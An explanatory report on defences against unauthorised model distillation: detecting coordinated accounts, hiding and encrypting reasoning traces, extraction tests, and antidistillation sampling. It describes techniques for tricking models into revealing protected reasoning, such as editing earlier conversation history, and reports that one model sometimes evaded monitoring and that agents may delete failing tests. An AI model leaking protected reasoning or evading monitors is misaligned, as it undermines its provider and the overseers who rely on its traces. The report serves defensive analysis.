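A provider can watch how customers use its model and close accounts that appear to be copying it, but a request sent for distillation can be word for word the same as an honest one. In February Anthropic gave an example, based on prompts it had seen, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by "complete and transparent reasoning". An ordinary customer could write the same prompt. It looked suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

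### What gives a campaign away

Anthropic looks for heavy use concentrated in a few areas, repetitive prompts, and requests for the material most useful for training a model. The warning signs in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory include new accounts that go straight to maximum use and subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business. Traffic that reappears elsewhere after a ban is another sign. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group, according to Anthropic's September report.

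All of these signs can have innocent explanations. A company that has just bought access may use the model heavily on the first day, and a business that sorts customer complaints sends the same prompt thousands of times with only the complaint changed.

*Inference-Layer Security* (2026), a paper on the abuse of AI services, sets out how a modelled distillation account might differ from a heavy honest user:

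| Feature | Distillation account | Heavy honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 4 | 5 |
| Requests per session | 33 | 25 |
| Share of use through the API | 95% | 25% |
| Average time between requests | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Variation in that time | 8 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Variety of prompt structures (entropy) | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The two accounts in the table send similar numbers of requests, so request counts do little to distinguish them. Regular timing and repetitive prompts are more useful signals. But the table's values are assumptions about how distillers behave, and its honest user mostly works outside the API. An honest company's automated software would also use the API, send requests at regular intervals and repeat its prompts.

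### Accounts that take turns

Timing can link accounts even when their prompts give nothing away. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, considers eight copies of a program that share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer and then moves to another account. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but the number in use stays close to eight. With 40 unrelated customers, that number would vary much more. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

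$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)}$$

Here X_i is the number of requests that account i has in progress at a given moment, N is the total for all the accounts, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. R is about 1 for unrelated customers and lower for accounts that take turns. If a program always keeps exactly one of two accounts busy, the total never changes and R is 0.

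Khilar's method works best when the provider has already identified some of the accounts. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, it took 20 minutes to rank the other accounts on the service by how likely they were to belong to the group. A randomly chosen member ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92 to 100% of the time, for several ways of dividing requests among the accounts. But one of the groups it linked this well was a legitimate company spreading its work over several accounts, since timing shows, in Khilar's words, "that accounts share machinery, not why".

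### When honest customers look like distillers

An earlier paper, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), tested how much a provider could learn from prompts alone. Khilar added simulated extraction campaigns of 50 accounts to a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Each account sent about as many prompts as an ordinary user. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. Three detectors that compared groups of accounts did much better. When the campaign used mathematics problems from a public dataset, the detectors caught it in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks.

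Campaigns were harder to catch when the accounts disguised them by also sending ordinary prompts. Two of the three detectors then missed the campaign every week, and the third caught it in 50 to 96% of weeks, depending on the test. Detection also fell sharply when the past traffic that the detectors treated as normal already contained part of the campaign.

Monitoring also flags honest customers. In one test, a group running a standard set of maths problems from 3 or 10 accounts triggered a detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. Companies often test a model this way before buying it. The detector identified accounts that shared an unusual interest, but not the reason for it.

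A better detector can't entirely solve this. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some honest group sends exactly the kind of requests that distillers would. A detector that catches distillers with probability p will flag the honest group with the same probability, which by itself causes false alarms in π × p of weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then

$$p \leq \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

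With α at 1% and π at 20%, the provider can catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks.

The same limit applies to a competitor that forwards real users' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did. If those requests look like everyone else's, analysing the prompts alone cannot identify them. Anthropic still detected that campaign, but a provider can also use payment details, network addresses and other metadata.

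Khilar's test was also easier than a real provider's task because the campaign made up at least 14% of the accounts in the main tests. A real provider might have to find 50 accounts among 100,000, which is 0.05%. When campaigns made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably without too many false alarms.

Monitoring can still make copying less effective, because a competitor that wants to stay hidden has to send less useful requests. Khilar trained a very small student model on what each campaign would have collected. After 3,000 exchanges, the easily detected campaign had raised the student's score on school mathematics by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector had raised it by 4.4. Khilar tested only one student model on one test, and a competitor with a large supply of real users' requests might not face the same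 trade-off.

### Anthropic's October results

The defences Anthropic described in October mostly target a narrower kind of behaviour. Distillers particularly want Claude's reasoning, and they try to get it with requests that ordinary customers seldom make, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a Chinese news report on the announcement, describes a two-stage classifier that blocks such requests with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. That rate may not apply to monitoring in general, because a competitor that asks only for working code is harder to recognise.

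Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, often within two hours of an attack starting. For comparison, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025.

An account banned after two hours can still collect some answers. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. At that rate, an account could collect about 70 exchanges in two hours, so a competitor would need about 14,000 accounts to collect a million, which would cost $420,000 at $30 each. If each account lasted a week, 170 accounts costing about $5,000 would be enough. Fast bans therefore make copying much more expensive, though a company of Alibaba's size could still afford it.

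Since 24 September Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The charge is meant to discourage repeated attempts. One laboratory had sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. At 10,000 tokens per request and $20 per million tokens, that would cost about $2,400, so the charge alone would hardly stop a determined company. Anthropic also lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying. Honest customers also pay when the classifier blocks them by mistake, but on average that should affect fewer than one request in 1,000.

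Distillers are paying customers, so Anthropic loses revenue when it refuses them. According to 许, Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. At the Opus price of $20 per million output tokens, each trillion tokens would be worth up to $20 million.

Anthropic's estimate of a 90 to 99% reduction refers to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which is now "10 to 100 times lower", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The estimate doesn't count final answers, so a distiller could lose 99% of the reasoning and still collect all the code it asked for. It also doesn't measure how much less a student model learns.

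Anthropic can only count the extraction it notices, so the true reduction could be smaller. The estimate also covers all its defences together, including "preserved thinking", which restricts access to Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic calls the evidence early and had not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

### When most flags are wrong

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags, if distillation is rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, and its classifier catches 90% of those sent for distillation and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If fewer than about 11,000 of the requests were sent for distillation, most of the flagged requests will be false positives.

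| Share of requests sent for distillation | Distillation requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |

The number of distillation requests differs between cases, but the number of honest requests flagged barely changes, because nearly all the requests are honest in every case.

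The true share is uncertain but could be low. In June, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that a related safeguard, against using Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development, would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If distillation were equally rare, only 21% of the flags in this example would be correct.

The harm from a false flag depends on how the provider responds. Blocking one answer is a nuisance, but banning a company whose product runs on the model could put it out of business. A provider can make wrongful bans less likely by waiting for several flags before it bans an account. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, the chance of five or more false flags in 100 honest requests would be about 7 in 100 million.

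In practice the mistakes won't be independent. A team testing the model on maths problems may look like a distiller all day, and the classifier could flag it repeatedly. Khilar therefore recommends that a person review such cases before the provider acts. Waiting for more evidence also gives distillers more time. An account that sends six requests a day, as in the Moonshot campaign, would take about a day to collect five flags.

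### Sharing evidence between companies

Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. An indicator might be a payment card, a network address or a repeated prompt. The US agencies want model providers, cloud companies and API aggregators to compare activity across their services, which could reveal a campaign that looks small on any one of them.

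If only one company improves its defences, distillers can move to another, as Moonshot reportedly did. Anthropic warns that this could undo the first company's efforts. It also admits that doing nothing is easier, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. A provider with weak defences can even gain the customers its rivals turn away.

Moving a competitor's traffic elsewhere still helps the company being copied, because the competitor no longer learns from its model. It does much less for a government that wants to preserve a national lead, especially if the competitor can switch to another American model and learn almost as much from it.

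Sharing has legal risks because the providers compete with each other. Exchanging details of stolen payment cards is fairly easy to justify as fraud prevention. But if the leading providers agreed on which companies to refuse, they could be accused of an illegal boycott. A start-up that one of them had wrongly flagged could also lose access to all their models. Some proposals would create an antitrust safe harbour to protect certain kinds of sharing from boycott claims.

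Privacy is a concern even before companies share anything, because a provider has to analyse many innocent customers' requests to find a few distillers. Transcripts are particularly sensitive. Anthropic found that the conversations DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had passed to Claude included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. Those users hadn't agreed to this, and giving the transcripts to another company as evidence would expose their data again. Timing records and payment details reveal less about what people wrote, but can still help identify them.

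### What a provider never sees

A provider's monitoring misses what a competitor asks other companies' models, and it may miss some requests sent through cloud platforms. The provider also can't track outputs after they leave its service. MiniMax had already collected answers by the time Anthropic detected its campaign.

Transcripts that a competitor buys are even harder to detect, because the original requests may have been honest, in which case even a perfect classifier would have had nothing to flag.

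## Does hiding a model's reasoning protect it?

Even when a provider can't tell a distiller from an ordinary customer, it can reveal less in each answer, mainly by hiding the reasoning trace.

### Why the working teaches more than the answer

Suppose a teacher model multiplies 47 by 68. Its reasoning trace might contain the steps 47 × 60 = 2,820, 47 × 8 = 376 and 2,820 + 376 = 3,196. A student model that trains on the trace learns easy steps that work for any multiplication, whereas one that trains only on the answer has to learn to get directly from the question to 3,196, which is little help when it has to multiply 52 by 39.

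A language model also does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token it writes. Writing out intermediate results lets it do more computing on a hard problem and use those results later. A student model trained only on final answers hasn't learned to do this.

Real traces can run to thousands of tokens and include false starts. When the teacher model reaches a contradiction and backtracks, the trace gives the student model an example of recovering from a mistake, which a polished answer doesn't. The trace matters less for programming, as Jiang found, because code already shows most of the working.

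### From hidden traces to summaries

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the reasoning traces and showed users a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the reasoning.

A few months later, DeepSeek instead let anyone read R1's reasoning traces. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning too, and some prominent early research on reasoning models built on it. Google soon started hiding the reasoning, probably for fear of distillation, as Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects.

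A customer can still ask a model to explain its answers when its reasoning trace is hidden. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such an explanation is new text and may leave out the false starts in the original trace, but a competitor can still train a model on it. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's actual traces.

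### How much does a summary hold back?

Anthropic compared training on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with training on summaries of it, using a pretrained model that had so far learned only to predict text. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, the model scored 80.4% after training on the full reasoning and 71.8% after training on the summaries.

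The gap has some value to Anthropic, because its own models took about six months to improve by a similar amount on this test, from 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November.

But 71.8% is a high score for a student that never saw the original reasoning. The share of the benefit that came through the summaries depends on what the student would have scored after similar training without Claude's help. If that score was 40%, training on summaries produced 79% of the improvement that training on full traces did. If it was 60%, the share was 58%. In both cases, a competitor with only the summaries would get more than half of the improvement. This is probably because a programming agent's commands and code show much of its method, and Anthropic can't hide those from the customer who is paying for them.

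OpenAI published a similar comparison on 20 November in its report on adversarial distillation, its name for unauthorised distillation. The fullest account of the experiment is in a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that users can see, and another on the full reasoning traces. It then gave both a little reinforcement learning and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and similar software.

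| Test | Stage | Summaries (%) | Full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

These scores come from tests in which the students could use about 520,000 tokens. With a limit of about 16,000, the result on ExploitBench reversed after reinforcement learning, and the student trained on summaries scored 18.0%, against 13.6% for the other. The other student had probably learned to think at length and ran out of tokens.

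The teacher's tasks were all permitted and its security work was defensive, but the students still got better at exploiting flaws. OpenAI concludes that students learn skills from full traces that apply beyond the original tasks. If so, a teacher's refusals may be less effective at limiting what a student learns than the gap in Kimi K3's exploit scores might suggest.

Reinforcement learning also made up for much of what the summaries lacked. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries scored about a ninth as much as the other student before reinforcement learning and four fifths as much after it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) shows that approximate traces, which a developer can assemble from what current APIs openly return, can improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces if reinforcement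 learning follows. The paper concludes that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

OpenAI's students did not end up equal, so the two results differ on how much ability a student loses by learning from an approximation. This may be because OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and it says it is still testing other students and training methods. A serious competitor would continue with reinforcement learning and could do much more of it, so the scores after that stage are the better guide. They suggest that hiding the reasoning leaves a competitor with a less capable model, or with extra training to do to make up the difference, but doesn't stop it from learning.

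### How the newer protections work

During a long task on Anthropic's API, the customer's software sends the whole conversation back with every request. That includes Claude's earlier reasoning, which Claude needs in order to continue. So Anthropic has to hand its customers the reasoning in a form they can't read. Suppose a customer's agent is repairing a bug:

1. Claude works out what to try and asks the agent's software to run a test. Along with this request, the API returns a "thinking block" with a signature. The signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, as Anthropic explains in its developer documentation.
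2. The customer's software runs the test, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back, leaving the block unchanged.
3. The API uses the signature to verify that Claude generated the block, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide for people who use Claude through Amazon's cloud.
4. On newer models, the API also checks that the instructions, tools and messages before the block are the same ones that produced it.
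5. If they match, Claude reads its earlier reasoning and carries on. If they don't, the API returns an error. A developer can choose to have the API drop the block instead, and Claude then continues without that reasoning.

What Anthropic calls preserved thinking is mainly a check on the earlier conversation. Encryption alone wasn't enough, because Claude has to be able to read the encrypted reasoning. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, a user who edited the earlier conversation could get Claude to print its reasoning in readable form. OpenAI had a similar problem in July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the people behind the campaign manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

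Anthropic applies the check to every API account on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation from them, but exempting older accounts presumably makes them more valuable to proxy resellers.

On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Claude can also read a block only if it comes from the account that created it or a linked account in the same organisation. If another account sends the block, the API drops it and continues without it. A distiller whose account Anthropic has banned therefore can't use its stored blocks from a new account. The restriction also protects honest customers who share a transcript without realising that the encrypted reasoning contains private information.

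Anthropic and OpenAI also limit which models can read a block of reasoning, because a distiller could otherwise take it from a well-defended model to an older one that is easier to trick into repeating it. Anthropic restricts transfers from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards, and OpenAI stops older model families from reading the reasoning of newer ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models also discard any reasoning that follows an edited message.

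### OpenAI's extraction test

OpenAI tested its protections by having six AI models try to extract reasoning from its own models. These attackers could change their approach after each reply, but they saw only what an outside user would see. The table shows their average success rate.

| Reasoning the attackers sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
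| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At these rates, a distiller who wanted a million traces from earlier requests would have needed about 1.9 million attempts against GPT-6 Astra, and would need 500 million against GPT-6.2 Astra. Making that many attempts would give classifiers and account bans far more chances to stop the distiller.

The success rate for current requests fell less, probably because checking for edited history doesn't help when the history hasn't been edited. For these requests, OpenAI relies more on training the model to refuse and on classifiers that look for leaked reasoning, including in the instructions the model sends to other software.

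An average success rate can also make the protection look stronger than it is, because a distiller looks for one attack that works and then repeats it thousands of times, until the provider notices. So a 0.2% success rate is less reassuring if the successes came from one reliable trick than if they were scattered at random. The model and the safeguards both changed between the two tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has started to apply some of the new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the test on that model would help to separate the two effects.

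### What honest customers lose

The new checks mostly burden developers who edit their conversations for ordinary reasons. A long task can produce more text than a model can process at once, so many agents replace the early messages with a summary. Others insert reminders or add tools halfway through. All of these edits change the text before a thinking block. If the API drops the reasoning, the model has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and can produce worse answers.

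Both companies recommend adding to a conversation instead of rewriting it, and both offer a function that shortens a conversation without breaking the check. Anthropic also lets developers change tools without editing earlier messages. Developers who adapt their software may save some money, because the API can reuse more earlier processing when the start of the conversation stays the same. Customers who use Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't need to change anything.

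Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem for customers who let agents act on their behalf. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what an agent did. He designs AI and robotics systems, and says that a trace often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, the agent may do something destructive before anyone stops it. For example, if an agent decides that the quickest way to make a failing test pass is to delete it, a customer who sees only the agent's actions won't find out until the test is gone, when the full trace might have shown the plan beforehand.

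O'Shei is right about the value of traces, but the November changes took little away from customers who followed the rules, because OpenAI had shown them only summaries since o1. His objection applies to OpenAI's earlier decision to hide the reasoning.

Outside researchers also lose access to hidden reasoning traces. They can read the full traces of open-weight models such as R1, but may not learn from these how the leading closed models reason. OpenAI's usage policy, in force since 20 November, explicitly forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by people who don't train models. An academic who wanted to check whether a summary matched the original reasoning would have to ask OpenAI for access.

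### Can providers do the checking instead?

Providers can answer that they read the reasoning on their customers' behalf. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have the model use tools. OpenAI says this system parallels its internal one, which covers the full reasoning. In a post on how far models can control their own reasoning, OpenAI also argues that reasoning traces "can provide valuable signals during both training and deployment". That supports its case for monitoring, but it is also why O'Shei wants to see the traces.

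A provider's monitor can catch an agent that tries to steal a password, but the provider is less likely to know that a particular customer never wants its agent to email suppliers at the weekend. The customer also has to trust the provider to report what it finds, including mistakes that reflect badly on its own model.

Full traces are also an imperfect record. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI pushed it to. A customer with the full trace could therefore still miss misbehaviour, but a summary adds to the risk because the model that writes it might leave out the incriminating sentence.

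For everyday work, a summary of the model's reasoning is usually enough. It tells a programmer roughly what the agent is trying to do, and the commands and changed files show what it did. The summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning after an accident, when an investigator needs to know whether the agent misunderstood an instruction or chose to ignore it. The customer also can't check the summary against the full reasoning.

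More detailed summaries would help customers, but they would also help competitors, who already learn a lot from the current ones. Providers could reduce this conflict by releasing full traces only for a small number of disputed tasks, because a customer investigating an accident needs just one trace and a distiller needs a great many. If Anthropic had released the trace for one request in every 1,000, the Alibaba campaign it reported in June would have yielded 28,800 traces, compared with the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1.

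## Can answers be altered so that they teach a competitor less?

A provider that hides its model's reasoning still has to send answers, and it could try to word them so that a student model learns less from them. But customers and distillers mostly want the same things from an answer. Someone learning maths wants to see every step of a solution, and a student model learns from the same steps. If the provider drops or muddles a step, the answer becomes less useful to both.

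Researchers have looked for ways to change a model's answers that readers would hardly notice but that would spoil the text as training data, an approach they call antidistillation. They have mostly tested it on models that return full reasoning traces. The leading American providers no longer return these traces, so they would have to alter the summaries, explanations and code that their customers use.

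### A game between provider and distiller

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues treat the conflict as a game. The provider first decides how to alter its model's answers, and the distiller then decides which of the altered answers to learn from most.

Let π_ref be the original teacher's probabilities for each possible answer, π_rel the probabilities after the provider has altered them, and π_eff the mix of answers that the student effectively trains on. The value v(x, y) measures how much the student gains from training on answer y to prompt x. The provider tries to minimise the most that the student can gain:

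$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}} \; \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[v(x,y)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad D(\pi_{\text{rel}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad D(\pi_{\text{eff}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{rel}}) \leq \rho$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts. For a single prompt, D(p‖q) is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible answers. It is zero when p and q are identical, and it grows as p assigns more probability to answers that are unlikely under q.

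The limit ε, the teacher's utility constraint, keeps the altered answers close to the originals so that customers still get roughly what they paid for. The limit ρ sets how much the student can adapt. A passive student has ρ = 0 and trains on every answer equally. A student with a larger ρ can give more weight to the useful answers, but it can't add answers that the provider never sent.

Each side has a simple best response to a fixed choice by the other:

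$$\pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}} \, e^{\eta v} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \, e^{-\lambda v}$$

The student puts more weight on valuable answers, and the teacher makes them rarer. The limits ρ and ε determine how large η and λ can be.

Suppose a distiller collects six answers, four of which the provider has spoiled. The spoiled ones have a value of 0 and the two good ones a value of 2. A passive student gives the good answers a third of the total weight. With η = 1, an adaptive student counts each good answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as heavily as a spoiled one. This raises the good answers' share to 79% and undoes much of the damage without another request to the provider.

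### Blending the teacher with a weaker model

To use its side of the rule, the provider needs a way to estimate v. It doesn't know which student a competitor will train, so it uses a small model of its own, a proxy student, as a stand-in. Allouah and colleagues take v to be the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the proxy's. An answer that is likely from the teacher but unlikely from the proxy probably contains something the student has yet to learn. Putting this v into the teacher's best response, and writing γ for the strength of the defence, gives

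$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma} \times \pi_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\gamma}$$

They call this defence Product-of-Experts because it multiplies the probabilities from two models. In practice they apply it to one token at a time.

Suppose a customer asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the teacher has written "The best way is to". The next word might be "pair", if the teacher goes on to match 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. It might also be "add", if the teacher adds the numbers one by one, or "guess". The probabilities below are made up.

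| Next word | Teacher | Proxy student | Blend at γ = 0.3 | Blend at γ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pair | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| add | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| guess | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

At γ = 0.65, a strength also tested in the paper, the clever method appears about a third as often as before. Most answers now use the slow method, which is still correct but which the proxy had already learned. The divergence from the original teacher rises from 0.10 at γ = 0.3 to 0.44 at γ = 0.65, so a provider with a strict limit ε on this divergence could use only the weaker setting.

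This protection also makes the answers worse for customers. The blend rarely produces the elegant solution and is three times as likely to produce a guess, because it copies the proxy's poor tendencies as well as its gaps in knowledge.

### Three other ways to spoil the lesson

Antidistillation sampling also uses a proxy student, but it looks for words that would make the proxy worse. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, adjust the teacher's score for each possible next word w:

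$$\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}{\tau} + \lambda \, \frac{\log p(w;\, \theta + \epsilon g) - \log p(w;\, \theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Here θ is the proxy's weights, τ is the sampling temperature, and g is the direction in which a small change to the weights most quickly increases the proxy's errors on a chosen task, such as maths. The small number ε sets the size of that change (it is unrelated to the limit in the game), and λ sets the strength of the defence.

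The provider wants to know how much training on each word would worsen the proxy. Testing this directly would take a trial training step for every word in the vocabulary, at every position in the answer. The formula avoids this by using a mathematical symmetry. For very small changes, the harm from training on a word is proportional to how much more likely that word becomes when the proxy gets worse. The provider therefore needs only two copies of the proxy, one normal and one slightly damaged, and favours words that are more likely under the damaged copy than under the normal one.

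Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student ended up less accurate than before training, while the teacher still got 70% right. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's word choice more random, harmed the student as much only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. But 70% is still a large drop from the roughly 87% that the same teacher scores without any defence.

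A provider can also let the teacher answer normally and then rewrite the result. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite each reasoning trace to make it worse training material while keeping the correct answer and a coherent argument. They improved the rewriter's instruction by having a model propose new versions, training proxy students on the rewritten traces and scoring each version by how much accuracy the students lost. Rewriting can also plant a watermark.

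Across several students and reasoning tests, rewriting reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, and stronger students lost more. The teacher's accuracy stayed the same or even improved, though rewriting requires running a second model. Accuracy here depends on the final answer, however, and Allouah and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting could considerably reduce the quality of the reasoning. This may be a large loss for customers who want to check the working, though it doesn't affect those who read only the answer.

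The last method protects token probabilities, for providers that still return them. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from conditional mutual information, I(X; Z | Y), where X is the text so far, Y is the correct next token and Z is the teacher's list of scores. It measures how much the scores still reveal about the text once the next token is known. In the earlier soup example, it would include what a student could learn from "stick" being more plausible than "freeze".

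One method passes the teacher's token scores through a matrix trained to keep the correct token ranked first while steering the student's weight updates away from the direction that would help it learn. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, the student's score on a set of 500 competition problems fell from 50.8% to 44.0%, and the teacher's fell from 53.8% to 50.4%.

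A distiller who noticed the defence could avoid much of the student's loss, which was about twice the teacher's, by ignoring the teacher's probabilities and training on the worked solutions in the dataset. The same student scored 49.4% that way, only 1.4 points less than it did by distillation without the defence. The best of the paper's four distillation methods reached 52.6% without the defence, so a distiller who gave up that method would lose 3.2 points, slightly less than the teacher did.

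### Simple alterations do little

Jiang's *DistillGuard*, which found that removing the teacher's reasoning hurt a student's maths but not its programming, also tested eight simpler defences. Three paraphrased the teacher's answers at different strengths, three replaced 5, 15 or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, and two cut long answers short at different lengths.

These alterations had little effect on what the student learned. It scored 69.4% in maths after training on the most heavily paraphrased answers, compared with 67.8% after training on unaltered ones. When 30% of the training answers were wrong, its conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but it kept at least 97% of its maths and programming scores. A real provider would have had to answer 30% of its customers' questions wrongly to achieve this.

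Jiang concludes that defences of this kind are generally insufficient. The results don't contradict those of Ma and colleagues, because Jiang's paraphraser tried to preserve the answer, while theirs tried to make it useless for training. Jiang also did not test antidistillation sampling. The student was already a capable model from the same family as the teacher, so bad training data would harm it less than it would harm a weaker model.

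### Why a passive student is too easy a test

Distillers already throw away bad answers from undefended models, but most tests of these defences assume that the distiller asks each question once, keeps every answer and trains on all of them equally. *The Distillation Game* compares a passive student with one that gives more weight to the useful answers.

| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Passive student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Time to generate answers |
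|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.00× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.93× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.64× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.00× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.85× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.33× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers an adaptive student's score by only about 5 points, the same as the teacher's, although a student that does not adapt seems to lose 23. Product-of-Experts lowers the adaptive student's score by about 7 points and the teacher's by 6. The small difference between the two defences could be due to chance, since the results are averages of only three runs. The difference in running time matters more to a provider, because antidistillation sampling would need almost three times as much computing for each answer.

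The adaptive student weights each answer by checking whether training on it would reduce the student's errors on a separate set of problems. A person could spot some of the low-value answers at a glance. One in the paper begins sensibly and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over.

Libon and colleagues got much of the same benefit by deleting such repetitions. They argue that judging whether a defence works requires specifying the attacker's query budget (how many requests it can make), its data budget (how many distinct prompts it has) and the interface (what the API lets it send and receive). They repeated Savani and colleagues' experiment with the same models and 5,231 arithmetic problems, changing one assumption at a time.

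The attacker can delete repetitions without making more requests, and this alone raised the student's accuracy above its level before training at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. When the attacker could ask again after a wrong answer, making twice as many requests as there were problems, the student recovered almost all of its accuracy at the defence's three weakest settings.

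The stronger settings are weak in a different way, because a distiller can repeat its questions. If a defended teacher is right 70% of the time, an honest customer who keeps asking until the answer is right needs at least 1.4 requests per question on average. Libon and colleagues allowed the attacker the same number of requests, and at the stronger settings it recovered nearly everything. A provider that makes its answers worse can hardly block repeated requests, because its customers need them too.

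The interface also mattered, because some APIs let the customer write the beginning of the model's answer. When the attacker started every answer with "First", the student gained about 5 more points. DeepSeek's API offers this option, but Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A defence that is fairly useful on one company's API could therefore be nearly useless on another's.

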